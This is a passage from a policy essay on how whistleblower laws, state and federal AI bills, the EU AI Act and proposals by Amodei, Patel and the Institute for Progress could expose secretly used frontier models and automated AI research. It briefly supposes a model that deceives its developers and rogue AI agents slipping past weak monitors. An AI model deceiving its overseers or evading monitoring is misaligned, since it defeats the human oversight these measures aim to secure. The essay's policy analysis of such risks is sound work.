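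The section doesn't protect covered employees who report to journalists or outside evaluators, so it wouldn't protect an employee for telling METR too much. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI accused him of roughly that.

New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's general labor law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report violations of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff, and allows them to go public if officials fail to act or the danger is imminent. Because the directive covers breaches of the law, someone who exposed a purely internal model would first face a dispute over whether the Act applied.

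People who do classified work have much more limited ways to report concerns. American intelligence employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and, by a set procedure, to the intelligence committees in Congress. If they give classified information to a reporter, they lose their whistleblower protection and may face prosecution, as Edward Snowden did. The inspector general and the committees may lack the expertise to judge a warning about an AI system. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

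### Bills in Washington and California

Several federal bills would give the federal government information about internal models, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, summarizes three of them. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain publicly how they review risks before using a model internally. It would also require them to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of those risks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The bill's sponsor has since revised it.

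The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to a rule about secret AGI. It would require developers to report an internal model that has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, even if nobody has been harmed. However, the bill describes a model that shows this ability "when unprompted". Read literally, that might exclude a model that did most of a company's research because researchers asked it to.

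The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report dangers to public safety or national security as well as violations of law. That would help employees whose company was doing something dangerous but legal. If the bill hasn't passed when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Another proposal, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes it as turning the states' common approach into a single national one. If the draft passed in 2027, states could do little about model development until 2030. That period would include 2028, the year by which leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic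 have estimated that AI will fully automate their research, according to the Institute for Progress.

Supporters and critics of the existing laws disagree about how far to trust companies' reports about themselves. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but says California still needs stronger independent assessment and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. Officials would have to rely on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions, which are all weak ways to detect a model that nobody outside the company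 has seen.

Audits could partly answer this objection. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026 that also requires annual independent audits of large developers, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). California legislators want to go further and station independent auditors inside the companies (PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026)). Auditors who work there every day would be much more likely to notice an undeclared model than officials who read a quarterly summary.

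California legislators introduced several AI bills on December 7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports AB 1, which he says would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. He also supports SB 27, a more aggressive bill that would limit how much computing power companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models in research. He expects some very good objections to it, and says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago because he would have worried too much that the state would implement it badly.

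### Waiting before building a successor

Dario Amodei has proposed a law requiring a similar delay. After training a model, a company would have to wait before using it to help develop a more capable one, at first for 60 to 90 days and later perhaps for much longer. A company that waits alone may fall behind, and a law would remove that obstacle. With a 90-day wait, a company could use a new model to help develop the next at most about four times a year, however fast its AI systems worked.

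Amodei's rule would impose a 90-day delay, but the company could stay silent throughout. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need to know when training had finished and check that the company wasn't already using the model for research.

Patel would also require that the public be able to use the model throughout the waiting period. Companies could first take time to build safeguards and would not have to release every model they trained, but they could not use an unreleased model to help build its successor. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let customers use a model, it shouldn't trust that model to develop the next generation.

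The comparison works well for a model that might deceive its developers, since such a model could do great harm inside the company, but less well for misuse. A model might behave well for a few hundred vetted researchers and still help a determined stranger make a biological weapon. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch the stranger could not catch a group of rogue AI agents either. That may often be true, but a company can also check its own staff and limit what they do, which it can't do with millions of customers. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already doubt that their companies can release their best models safely, so the amendment might stop those models from doing AI research for a long time, which Patel would probably count as a success.

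His amendment would be the most direct measure against capability secrecy, but customers might still be unable to test a model's ability to do frontier AI research, which matters most in an intelligence explosion. Patel says it might be sensible for public models to refuse such research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. Customers then couldn't test this ability, though outside evaluators could if they had access to the unrestricted version. The amendment also wouldn't affect a company that used a hidden model only for trading or hacking, because it applies only to building a successor.

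### Disclosing automated AI research

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants companies to publish much more about how far AI is automating their research. Fist and colleagues list five kinds of information: the general science of AI progress, AI's ability to do specific research tasks, each company's progress toward automating its research, its risk management and incidents, and the documents that describe how its models should behave. Information about each company's progress toward automation would reveal the most about an intelligence explosion.

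They think the commercial and security drawbacks are manageable, because most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends. They would make exceptions for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. They point out that OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-3 in 2020, so disclosure would partly be a return to earlier practice.

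But they would not make all of this compulsory. They want Congress to require public disclosure about risk management and model behavior, incident reports to the government, and protection for whistleblowers. Companies would decide whether to publish technical trends and their progress in automating research, ideally under pressure from their own staff. A company could therefore describe its safety procedures in detail without revealing the most important fact, that an AI did nearly all its research. The Institute for Progress is cautious because it doubts that anyone yet knows how much automation will speed up progress. It cites Epoch AI's tests, which showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. But officials can't resolve that doubt without the numbers that companies would be free to withhold.

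### The public or the regulator?

The table separates what each rule or proposal would tell the public from what it would tell the government.

| Rule or proposal | What the public learns | What the government learns | Secrecy it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | That a large developer has trained or started a frontier model, and how it manages risk | Summaries of risks from internal use | Existence secrecy for large companies, and some capability secrecy toward state officials |
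| EU AI Act | Little until the model reaches the market | That a model has passed the threshold, if the Act applies | Capability secrecy toward the Commission, in part |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Not necessarily anything | That an internal model can automate AI research | Capability secrecy toward the federal government |
| Amodei's waiting period | Nothing by itself | Whatever it needs to enforce the wait | None by itself |
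| Patel's amendment | What the public version can do | The same, at least | Capability secrecy toward the public, except for abilities the public version refuses to use |
| Institute for Progress's voluntary disclosures | How far a company has automated its research | The same | Capability secrecy, for companies that take part |

A duty to inform a regulator is easier to defend than a duty to publish, since a company can hand over details that would be dangerous or valuable to rivals if made public. It also lets officials act before a launch. But it depends on officials understanding what they receive and wanting to act on it, and they may prefer to keep it secret. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used encryption, they told the government promptly, but the public found out later. A government that wanted a company's AGI for itself might have even less reason to tell anyone.

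Daniel Kokotajlo argues for publishing capabilities while protecting the models themselves, partly because telling the public doesn't depend on any one official. Regulators could also publish some of what they receive. New York's annual report, due from January 2028, may include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety except trade secrets and security details. California's annual reports begin a year earlier, but the law requires them to cover only incidents and whistleblowers' reports, with the names removed.
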